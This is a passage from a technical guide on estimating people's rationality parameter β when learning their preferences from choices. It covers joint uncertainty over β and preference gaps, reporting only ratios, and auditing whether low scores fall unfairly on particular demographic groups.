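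A learner that is unsure of β should consider several values, especially since overestimating β can do more harm than underestimating it. In the earlier example, where Ann picked x nine times out of ten, a learner that assumed a β of 5 gave odds of 22 to 1 that she didn't care. If it starts with equal probabilities for βs of 0.2, 1 and 5, it gives odds of 14 to 1 that she prefers x, because her one mistake now mainly lowers the probability that β is 5.

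This works because the size of the possible preference is fixed at 2. When the gap is also unknown, the learner has to track which gap goes with which β. If Ann's log-odds are 2, a β of 1 goes with a gap of 2, and a β of 4 with a gap of 0.5. Reporting separate ranges for β and the gap would suggest that a β of 4 could go with a gap of 2, a combination that predicts she almost never errs.

If a method identifies only ratios, developers should report only ratios and state the assumption behind them. For example, they can report that Ann's β is twice Bob's on cooking questions, assuming the two have the same tastes. If they reported that Ann's β is 2, someone might use that number in another task, where β's unit may be different.

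### Auditing scores across groups

Before using the scores, developers should check whether low scores go mainly to people of a particular age, sex, education or background. They should also calculate how much influence each group loses. When the learner compares two equal and opposite preferences, an answer shifts the log-odds between them in proportion to β. Thirty people with a β of 0.6 therefore have as much influence as 18 people with a β of 1.

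One group may score lower than another without being less careful, because differences in preferences, information, beliefs or constraints can look like differences in the quality of decisions, as Choi and colleagues point out. Developers can compare the groups on questions with known answers and on repeated questions. If a group does as well as the others on both but scores low on ordinary comparisons, dissent is a more likely explanation than carelessness.

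The difficulty of the questions can also create a difference between groups. Belzil and Jagelka found that women's effort depended more than men's on the complexity of the questions, and less on stakes and fatigue. A comparison of men and women could therefore give different results on simple and complex questions, or at the start and end of a long session. Developers should repeat the audit with a simpler format and shorter sessions. If the difference shrinks, they should change the questions before they reduce anyone's weight.
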